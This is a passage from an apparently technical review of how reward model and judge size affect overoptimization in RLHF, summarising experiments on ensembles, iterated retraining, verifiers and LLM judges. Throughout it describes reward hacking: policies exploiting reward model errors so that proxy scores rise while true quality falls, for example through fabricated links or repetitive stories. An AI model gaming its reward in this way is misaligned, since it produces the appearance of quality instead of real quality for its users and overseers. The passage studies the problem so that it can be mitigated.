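Under PPO, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization, and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times larger, which limited the policy's improvement. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty with a single reward model acted much like early stopping, so it did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance. An ensemble can improve the gold reward at a given distance because it changes which responses earn a high reward.

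The table below gives the share of prompts on which a policy trained or selected with an ensemble beat one that used a single reward model of the same size, as judged by the gold model.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
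| 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the 1.4B policy, and under best-of-n they helped most at that size. So matching the policy's size did not remove the errors that a single reward model makes. Under PPO, results varied by about three points between reward models, so the differences between sizes mean little. The 1.3B runs also lasted twice as long, because the policy learned more slowly from the larger reward models.

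Each ensemble had five times as many parameters as the model it was compared with, so these win rates don't show whether a developer should prefer one large reward model or several small ones. A fair test would compare five 44M models with one 220M model, all trained on the same data.

Coste and colleagues argue for ensembles partly because they cost less than a larger reward model, which has to start from a larger pretrained model that is expensive to create. An ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of a model the developer already has. This argument is weaker when developers can download open models in many sizes, as NVIDIA did for its Qwen-based judge, and stronger when the policy is already the largest model available, since there may be no bigger model to start from.

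Running an ensemble takes as much computation as running one model with the same total parameters. If OpenAI had scored InstructGPT's responses with five 6B reward models instead of one, scoring would have taken 60 billion operations per token instead of 12 billion. That would have added less than 3% to the total computation for PPO with the 175B policy. Most of the benefit came from the first few members. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four, but usually little from four to five.

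Some versions use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one underlying model and differ only in their final layers, and others whose members each have their own small LoRA matrices. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. But models that share more of their parameters have fewer ways to make different mistakes.

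### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only remove errors on which its members differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

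In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors by comparing the reward models with another learned judge, and they prove that any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all the reward models.

They also tested five judges on mathematics problems by having them choose among 32 answers from a 360M model. Choosing by the five judges' average score picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the judges did individually, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Unlike in Coste's experiments, more elaborate ways of combining scores did not clearly pick better answers than the average. The 360M model rarely solved a problem, so the test had little power to distinguish between methods.

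An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five reward models score padded answers too highly, a penalty for disagreement won't correct them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some exploits remained because every reward model made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste's did. Pretraining each member separately loses the compute savings that made ensembles attractive.

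Simulations may also make ensembles look better than they would be with human labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the added errors did not favour any particular kind of response. People's errors are less random, and if many labelers favour long answers, all five reward models will probably learn to favour them too, as would a single larger one.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

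The experiments so far used a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining it on fresh preferences. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, and the coefficients stay the same. Adding up the gains from each round gives

gold reward = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k. At the same total distance, going from one round to two adds 0.69bd, and going from three to four adds only 0.29bd. Since the gain is proportional to b, it should be larger for small reward models, which have the most trouble with unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

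In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy, a 7B gold model and reward models of 70M or 160M. In each round, they used the gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps.

With the 70M reward models, overoptimization was severe in the first round, and gold scores turned negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive scores even at high KL distances. Improvements shrank after the third round, as Gao's formula would suggest, although the match is loose because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. Some overoptimization remained with every method.

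Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover, even when the next reward model was better. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, though it limited how much the policy could change.

The researchers also tried different ways of reusing data and models from earlier rounds. They either pooled all the preferences to train one reward model, or kept the reward model from every round and combined their scores. At 70M, averaging the separate models' scores was no better than using the latest model alone. Pooling the data worked best, even though it used only one reward model and the ensemble used up to four. The small amount of data in each round may explain this. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons,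 and each model in this ensemble was trained on preferences for only 1,000 prompts.

Moving from 70M to 160M parameters improved every method, especially ensembles. By the fourth round, using either the ensemble's average score or its lowest came close to the results from pooled data. Wolf and colleagues conclude that combining reward models works better when each one is more capable. Splitting a fixed number of parameters among many very small reward models therefore looks like a poor choice, at least with so little data for each.

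The two reward models were about 0.17 and 0.39 times the size of the policy, so the experiment didn't test a reward model as large as the policy. The larger reward model also made it safer to start each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Wolf and colleagues suggest that overoptimization is less severe with larger reward models, which leaves the policy in a better state for the next round.

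## Training runs on real preference data

Simulations leave out most of the mistakes people make because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Real preference data includes those mistakes, but researchers then have no gold reward to check against, so they judge the trained policy with a second reward model or a set of benchmarks. They can only occasionally afford human evaluation.

### Anthropic's split-half test

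In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea of a held-out test set. Anthropic had about 140,000 comparisons from crowdworkers' conversations with its models. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies in some conversations, and in others had tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate set of reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models, on each half. They then trained a policy against a reward model from the first half and used those from the second half only to score its responses. If the policy exploited a quirk found only in the first half of the data, its score from the first-half model would keep rising but its scores from the second-half models would not.

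Anthropic used seven model sizes from 13M to 52B parameters, each about four times the previous one. In one experiment, it trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52B reward model. In the other, it trained each policy against a reward model of the same size as the policy.

The training and held-out reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model's average was higher. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less reliable as the policy's score rises, and that larger reward models are more robust. Much of the evidence that larger ones are more robust comes from small policies trained against reward models of the same size. Judged by the 52B held-out model, these policies eventually did poorly, and worse than small policies trained against the 52B reward model.

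Every matched pair had a size ratio of 1, so a reward model as large as its policy was not necessarily robust. The small reward models probably scored any policy's responses inaccurately.

The small policies may have caused some of the failure, though. Models with 52B parameters had written nearly all the responses in Anthropic's comparisons, so the reward models had little training data that resembled a small policy's writing. Small policies were also harder to train stably, and the researchers had to stop some runs early.

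Their other evidence of robustness was that larger held-out models gave the seven policies a wider spread of scores. This mainly shows that larger reward models are better at telling strong policies from weak ones. A more accurate reward model also tends to put larger gaps between scores, because its training rewards confidence when it is right. Neither effect shows how well a reward model holds up against a policy trained to exploit it.

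The split-half test can't detect errors that both halves of the data share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. For instance, their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Reward models trained on either half could learn to reward fake links, so both scores would rise as the policy invented more of them. The 52B training and held-out models also had the same pretraining, so they probably shared more mistakes than a 52B and a 13M model would. This may have made the 52B training model look better than it was.

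The researchers also found a mistake that their reward models shared. In the example, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other reply is a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the confident reply much higher. People had written both replies for a test, but the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may be why the error was so large.

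The policies in these experiments could write at most 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, so they had little chance to exploit a preference for long answers. A length limit closer to normal use might have exposed more differences between reward models.

Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare versions of a 52B policy from different points in training. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers saw. A good part of the gap arose because the policy wrote only one reply in training, to a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' test the two versions wrote all the replies. When the researchers had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' choices, but a gap remained.

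Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies had learned to recommend therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected data. Crowdworkers testing for harm had picked the worse reply at each turn, so the data taught the reward models what to avoid but contained few thoughtful answers to difficult requests. Even a 52B policy trained against a 52B reward model reached harmlessness scores at the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness still had room to improve. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons would have had the same gap in its data.

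According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness comparisons, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy about twice as much as doubling its parameters. OpenAI had found that doubling the model's size helped more for summaries. Whether more data or a larger model helps more therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much data a developer already has.

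In a controlled test, Anthropic trained two 52B policies using equal numbers of comparisons. All the comparisons for the first policy came from Anthropic's earliest model, while two-thirds of those for the second came from improved models, including policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the fresher data alone accounted for its advantage.

### Larger reward models for the same policy

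Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI later ran what was then the largest published test of this kind, described in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024). They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters. They trained the reward models on preference pairs for ordinary conversation and on correct-or-incorrect labels for mathematics and programming.

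Most of their runs used a 9B policy. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). The researchers varied the size of the reward model, the number of responses per prompt and the algorithm. The relative compute in the table is an estimate for GRPO, based on the earlier per-token approximations. It assumes responses of equal length and excludes the compute used to train the reward model.

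| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Relative compute (GRPO) | Average, GRPO | Average, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 1.0 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 1.4 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 5.7 | 53.9 | 53.6 |

The 32B reward model did better in all four comparisons, though by at most 1.6 points. Its advantage was about half as large with 16 responses per prompt as with four. With GRPO, switching to the larger reward model at four responses per prompt worked better than quadrupling the number of responses, and took about a third of the compute. Hou and colleagues consider both changes worth the extra compute, but suggest using no more than about four to eight responses per prompt.

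The effect of reward model size varied across the benchmarks in these averages. Under PPO with four responses per prompt, the larger reward model added 2.1 points on MATH and 2.5 on GPQA but only 0.3 on LiveCodeBench. On MMLU, the policy scored 71.4 before training, 70.4 after training with the 32B reward model, and 71.0 after training with the other reward model. The researchers did not report margins of error, so differences of this size could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the larger reward model doing better in all four averages.

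On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted the noise in people's preferences. The smaller one may instead have taught a style that AlignBench's judge, itself a language model, scored highly. NVIDIA's small reward models had put more weight on style, and Hou and colleagues did not report an AlignBench score adjusted for style, so either explanation could be right.

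Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similarly modest benefits from a larger reward model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13B policy with PPO, using 13B and 70B reward models trained on the same 61,000 preference pairs. The policy averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks before training, 62.2 with the 13B reward model and 62.8 with the 70B one. Most of the 70B model's extra gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 53 to 58. They recommend a large reward model but note that developers short of compute can get almost as good results with the 13B one.

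The 70B reward model looked far better under best-of-16 in these results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The BBH scores under PPO are calculated from the reasoning averages that Ivison and colleagues published.

| Setup | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | BBH, best-of-16 | BBH, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B reward model | 60.5 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| 70B reward model | 67.0 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 49.8 |

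The untrained policy scored 46.0 on GSM8K and 49.5 on BBH. On GSM8K, most of the larger reward model's advantage under best-of-16 carried over to PPO. On BBH, the larger reward model added almost ten points under best-of-16 and nothing under PPO. Best-of-n applies the reward model directly to the test questions, whereas a policy trained with PPO answers them without it, relying on what it learned from other prompts. A better reward model therefore may not produce a better policy if the training prompts don't exercise the skill being tested. Hou and colleagues also found that policy training captured much less of the benefit than best-of-n did.

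Ivison and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the prompts. When they trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B reward models led to large gains, and the best policy reached 62. The 13B reward model trained on the same 61,000 pairs did worse whenever the prompts came from outside its training data.

Their PPO experiments started the value model from the reward model's weights, as OpenAI did, so the runs with a 70B reward model presumably had a 70B value model too. Better predictions from the value model could account for some of the improvement. But a larger reward model also helped in Hou and colleagues' GRPO runs, which had no value model, so a larger value model can't be the whole explanation.

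The best KL penalty also depended on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 with the 13B reward model and 0.0325 with the 70B one. When they weakened the penalty, the policy trained with the 13B reward model became much worse overall, while the policy trained with the 70B one still did well. NVIDIA's researchers found a similar pattern in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Their 8B policy, trained with a 72B reward model, scored 73.8 on AIME 2025 with a KL penalty and their other stabilising measures, and 75.0 without them, so training with a large reward model may have worked slightly better without the added measures.

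Even a reward model more than five times the policy's size didn't prevent overoptimization. Ivison and colleagues continued training their best 13B policy against the 70B reward model for three passes through the prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, kept rising. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, peaked after about half a pass, and its GSM8K score peaked after one. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a policy it scored highly was almost bound to do well on AlpacaEval 2, and that benchmark alone would not have shown the decline.

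A large reward model can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Ivison and colleagues trained an 8B policy built on Llama 3, which initially averaged 61.3. An 8B reward model raised that to 64.9 and a 70B one to 65.8. But when they added extra mathematics and programming prompts to training with the 70B reward model, the policy's average fell to 58.9, below its initial score, and its reasoning score dropped from 58.6 to 40.6. The same mixture had barely affected the 13B policy, so the prompts can't be the only cause. But NVIDIA also saw runs collapse on prompts unlike those in its 72B reward model's training data.

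A larger reward model does seem to help with unfamiliar tasks in some cases. Hou and colleagues trained process reward models on step-by-step labels only for mathematics, then used them to pick answers to GPQA's science questions. The 9B model failed almost completely, while the 32B model did about as well as a reward model trained only on final answers.

In all of these training runs with policies of 7B to 13B, the smallest reward model was as large as the policy. The small gains from larger reward models could mean that results level off once the sizes match, or that each increase in size brings a smaller improvement than the last. To tell which is true, researchers would also need to train the same policies with reward models smaller than the policies.

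### Larger policies for the same reward model

Hou and colleagues kept a 32B reward model and the training procedure the same while increasing the policy from 9B to 200B, about six times the size of the reward model. The average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 percentage points to 1.9.

They suspect that errors in the reward model hold back larger policies. This would be the ceiling described earlier, where the reward model can't tell good responses from excellent ones. Anthropic's results give this some support. One of its reward models picked the preferred reply 74% of the time when the replies came from Anthropic's earliest model. Its accuracy fell to 70% when an earlier reward model had already selected the best of several replies, and to 67% for replies from policies trained with RLHF. Better responses were harder to compare, although the reward model had also seen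 fewer of them in training.

The stronger policy may also have had less to gain, because large models get more questions right before reinforcement learning starts and so have fewer mistakes to fix. One way to allow for this is to measure each gain as a share of the points the policy was short of a perfect score. The 9B policy started at an average of 32.3 on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 removed 6.5% of a 67.7-point shortfall. For a gain of 1.9 to remove the same share, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71, which would have been very high for an ordinary chat model in 2024. On this estimate, a higher starting score accounts for only part of the smaller gain. But the questions a strong model still gets wrong are the hardest, so there is no reason to expect it to fix them at the same rate.

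NVIDIA's results for Nemotron-Cascade, from before and after its 8B and 14B policies trained with the 72B reward model, allow the same calculation.

| Benchmark | 8B policy | 14B policy | Shortfall removed, 8B | Shortfall removed, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 to 89.9 | 76.9 to 93.1 | 64% | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 to 67.3 | 63.1 to 72.3 | 24% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 to 67.3 | 68.3 to 71.3 | 9% | 9% |
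| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 to 33.3 | 34.5 to 38.8 | 4% | 7% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 to 75.1 | 81.1 to 81.8 | 12% | 4% |

The larger policy gained fewer points than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks, as in Hou's experiment, although the difference on GPQA Diamond was only 0.1. But as a share of the points it could still gain, its improvement matched or exceeded the smaller policy's on every benchmark except AIME 2025. Its higher starting scores are therefore enough to explain its smaller gains on ArenaHard and LiveCodeBench. Because the two policies are close in size, these results can't rule out a problem that appears only in much larger policies.

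Hou and colleagues also replaced the 32B reward model with a 200B one, as large as their largest policy, and the larger policies again gained less. This suggests that a larger reward model alone would not have solved the problem. The 200B reward model may still have been too inaccurate, because it can learn the same errors from the same data.

The larger policies may also have changed less during training. Hou and colleagues used the same training procedure at every size, and a procedure that works well at 9B could be too cautious at 200B. In Gao's simulations, the larger policy also changed less and gained less, and it did not exploit its reward model more.

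Anthropic's curves allow policies of different sizes to be compared at the same KL distance from their starting points. When these policies trained against the same 52B reward model, their scores rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance for much of training. Larger policies started with higher scores but gained about as much as smaller ones over the same distance. Reward model scores have no maximum, unlike benchmark percentages, so a strong policy still has room to improve. This pattern is consistent with Hou's larger policies having had less to gain or having moved less, though Anthropic measured improvement with reward models, which make errors.

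When the reward comes from checking whether a task succeeded, larger policies don't seem to be at a disadvantage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared policies of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters that learned to complete tasks with software tools. The 7B policy learned fastest, trained most stably and reached the highest success rate. When the only reward was for completing the task, the 1.5B policy struggled to make clear early progress. These results fit the view that reward model errors partly limit large policies, since checking for success produces fewer errors. But the comparison with reward model training is loose, because the tasks were different and the 7B policy's higher final success rate may partly reflect a better start.

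Starting scores and reward model errors probably both contributed to the decline that Hou and colleagues found. Their results are only weak evidence that large policies exploit small reward models, because the 200B policy still improved. The evidence for exploitation would be stronger if that policy's benchmark scores had risen and then fallen while the reward kept rising. In a long run with more than 200,000 prompts, benchmark scores mostly levelled off as the reward rose. Raychev and colleagues saw a rise and fall with judges that reason in writing. Their largest policy reached the highest peak but was the first to decline.

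### Verifiers for mathematics problems

An earlier experiment at OpenAI tested which of the two models a developer should make larger. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned one GPT-3 model, the generator, to write solutions, and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each by whether its final answer was right. At test time, the system wrote 100 new solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. The verifier works like a reward model in best-of-100 sampling, but it learns from whether answers are correct instead of from people's preferences.

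A 6B generator with a 6B verifier did slightly better than a single attempt by a fine-tuned 175B model. Cobbe and colleagues then varied the two sizes separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier.

This is partly because a verifier can only choose from the solutions it receives. If a small generator solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, 100 attempts will include a correct solution only 39% of the time, and no verifier can do better than that. If a larger generator solves it once in 50 attempts, the chance rises to 87%. A small, imperfect verifier paired with the larger generator can therefore return a correct solution more often than a perfect verifier paired with the small generator.

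The result therefore favours putting more capacity into the generator when it often fails to produce any good answer. It is weaker evidence for tasks where the generator can already write a good response and the hard part is recognising it. Like GopherCite, the system used the verifier only to choose among finished answers, so the generator could not adapt to the verifier's mistakes.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the small verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking each step. Such heuristics can work well on a generator's usual output, because its wrong solutions may tend to look different from its right ones. They are less reliable when the verifier chooses from many more solutions. With the 6B models, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored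 highly. The decline began at a KL distance of only about 5 nats, even though the verifier was the same size as the generator.

Verifiers became more useful with more training data. On small training sets, using a verifier to choose an answer was no better than taking a single attempt from a fine-tuned model. The 175B system needed fewer training problems than the 6B system before its verifier helped, although its generator was larger too.

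The researchers also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the verifier's top-rated solutions, instead of relying on the highest score alone. With 100 solutions, the best results came from counting only the top three to five, and with 3,200, from counting about the top 30. A wrong solution could still get the highest score, but it needed several others with the same wrong answer to win the vote.

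## Experiments with judges that answer in text

A reward model that outputs a single number gives the same score each time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge may write something different on each run, so developers can run it several times and combine the results. They can also let it reason for longer. If these methods work well enough, a small judge could replace a much larger one.

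### From a written verdict to a reward

The simplest generative judge compares two responses. Raychev and colleagues gave theirs an instruction and two responses, labelled A and B, and asked which better fulfilled the instruction. An answer-only judge writes just the letter, while a thinking judge writes its reasoning first. If swapping the responses changed the judge's preference, the researchers excluded the pair from the policy's training.

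Other judges score each response separately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the judge give each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Several responses to one prompt could easily tie, so the researchers used as the reward the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 60% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 5, the reward is 7.1.

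*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built at DeepSeek. The judge first writes principles that suit the question, then critiques the responses based on those principles, and finally scores each response from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average over several benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

### Running a small judge many times

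DeepSeek's judge started from Google's Gemma 2 27B. To combine several runs, the researchers added up the scores. Suppose four runs give one response 7, 8, 6 and 8, and give another 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first run is a tie and the second response scores higher in the third, but the totals are 29 and 27, so the first response wins. Each run can produce different principles, so the total can reflect more than one way of looking at the question.

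Some critiques are poor, so the researchers trained a second 27B model to predict which ones led to a correct verdict. They counted only the half it rated better. These are the results on RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better response.

| Judge | Runs combined | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 27B | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27B | 8 | 87.7 |
| 27B | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B, better half of critiques | 8 | 89.8 |
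| 27B, better half of critiques | 32 | 90.4 |
| 236B | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | 1 | 88.4 |

With 32 runs, the 27B judge matched a single run of the 671B judge, which is 25 times its size. But the comparison is unfair to the larger judges. The team lacked the resources to train them fully, so they got less data and no reinforcement learning. A 27B judge that had also skipped reinforcement learning scored 84.5 in one run and 85.3 with eight, well short of the 671B judge's 88.4. The 27B judge therefore caught up partly because it was better trained, not only because it was run repeatedly.

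At 16-bit precision, the 27B judge takes 54 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 1,340 for the 671B model. But the 671B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37B parameters per token, so writing 32 critiques with the 27B judge takes about 23 times as many operations as writing one critique of the same length with the larger model.

Writing more helps a judge on some tasks more than others. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, scored 95.6 on RewardBench's reasoning questions but 73.3 on safety, where the 27B generative judge scored 88.0 in a single run. The team tested R1 on a sample of only 300 questions. On a benchmark of answers that can be checked, a 27B reward model that outputs a number scored 66.7, while the generative judge scored 60.4 with 32 runs.

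Liu, Wang and colleagues show that extra computation can improve a small judge's verdicts on fixed pairs. They did not train a policy with the judge, so their results do not show whether the better verdicts would also make it more effective for training one. They say its slowness is an obstacle to using it for large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Larger judges for the same policy

The most thorough test so far, by Raychev and colleagues (October 2026), uses creative writing, where no rule can check the answer. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, with judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters and policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

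The gold judge was a 32B answer-only model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. As in Gao's simulations, the gold judge then labelled new pairs to train the smaller judges, and later rated the policies trained with those judges.

The policies learned through online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks which one to make more likely.

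Raychev and colleagues saved each policy's stories every ten steps and placed all the saved versions on one Elo scale, the kind of rating that ranks chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, as decided by the gold judge. The table gives the average rating of each run's five best versions. (The 1326 comes from subtracting the published gap between the two kinds of judge.)

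| Policy | Judge | Trained by answer-only judge | Trained by thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

A 4B policy benefited from training with judges larger than itself. With answer-only judges, the policy trained by the 14B judge would beat the one trained by the 4B judge about 72% of the time. Results with thinking judges also improved beyond 4B, although the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one.

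The researchers summarised all 16 combinations with a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time a model doubles in size. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy added 176 points and doubling the judge added 136. For thinking judges, the figures were 119 and 116. The gain from a larger policy includes the larger model's advantage as a writer before training, so it overstates how much more the larger policy learned from the judge.

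Increasing the size of an answer-only judge from 4B to 14B, about 1.8 doublings, added 163 rating points, or 90 per doubling. The formula predicts 136 per doubling, so the benefit may shrink somewhat once the judge is larger than the policy. The difference could also be noise, because the formula typically misses a rating by about 51 points.

A developer with a fixed number of parameters would most like to know how to divide them between the policy and the judge. With 12B parameters and an answer-only judge, an 8B policy with a 4B judge beat a 4B policy with an 8B judge by 1645 to 1513. With thinking judges, the 8B policy lost by 1402 to 1488. The formula predicts that the 8B policy would lead by 40 points with answer-only judges and by 3 with thinking judges. Each comparison rests on only two training runs, and the results differ from the predictions by about 90 points in opposite directions,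 so they don't establish that the best division depends on the kind of judge.

The experiment varied the judge's size only with a 4B policy and the policy's size only with a 4B judge, so it can't show whether an 8B policy benefits more from a large judge than a 4B policy does. Establishing a rule about size ratios would require that comparison.

The size comparisons also used a single value of β, the setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting point. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's best gold rating from under 400 to 1,122. Setting β too high for a small policy could lower its rating by more than a larger judge would raise it.

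### More accurate judges, worse policies

The thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs of stories, but they trained the lower-rated policy in seven of eight matched pairings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6B parameters. Across all eight pairings, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 107 rating points, equivalent to winning about 65% of comparisons.

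Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more of what they had gained. They fell by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 at step 320 to 1,972 at step 460. Over the same period, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These gold ratings come from a separate scale and can't be compared with those in the table.)

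Larger policies peaked sooner under a 4B thinking judge. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their peak when training ended. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a larger policy exploits a fixed judge faster. But under a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450, close to the end of training. Both judges had the same number of parameters, so the size ratio between judge and policy can't explain the difference.

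A 4B thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of training and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained a better policy.

Either the written reasoning or the training method could explain why the thinking judges were easier to exploit. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, while the thinking judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the right verdict regardless of the reasoning they used.

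The gold judge may also have favoured the answer-only side, because it was an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with smaller answer-only models from the same family. As a check, the researchers had a different 235B Qwen3 model compare the best stories from each side, using 4B policies trained by 4B and 14B judges. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, whereas the gold ratings of the same versions imply about 60. The answer-only side's advantage was therefore much smaller under the second judge, if there was one at all.

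High ratings didn't guarantee varied writing. When a 4B answer-only judge trained a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best version opened with the same line. A reader would tire of this quickly, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect it.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how much the ratings would vary with different random seeds. Ratings could change quickly even within a run, and one policy gained about 130 points in ten steps. Every judge and policy came from the same model family, and the task was creative writing, on which people often disagree. The finding that larger judges help is better supported than the ranking of the two kinds of judge, because it appears with both kinds and doesn't depend on whether the gold judge favours one of them.

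### Thinking judges that seemed to win

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale had found a seemingly opposite result. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. They used its scores on about 164,000 responses to train Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters, then used those judges to train policies of 4B, 7B and 8B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

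All the answer-only judges eventually failed. The policies got nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, which agrees with the October study. But even the 14B judge, which was 3.5 times the size of the smallest policy, didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

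Policies trained with 4B and 8B thinking judges had gold scores that kept rising. The table shows how closely these judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
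| 4B, thinking, trained only on verdicts | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, thinking, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, thinking, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The gold judge rated policies trained with a 4B thinking judge far above those trained with a 14B answer-only judge, although the 4B judge had the second-lowest agreement and the 14B judge had the highest. The 4B judge may not have needed more computation. If the prompt and response take 600 tokens and the reasoning takes 1,000, the 4B judge needs about 13 trillion operations per score and the 14B judge about 17 trillion, though the 4B judge takes longer because it writes out its reasoning.

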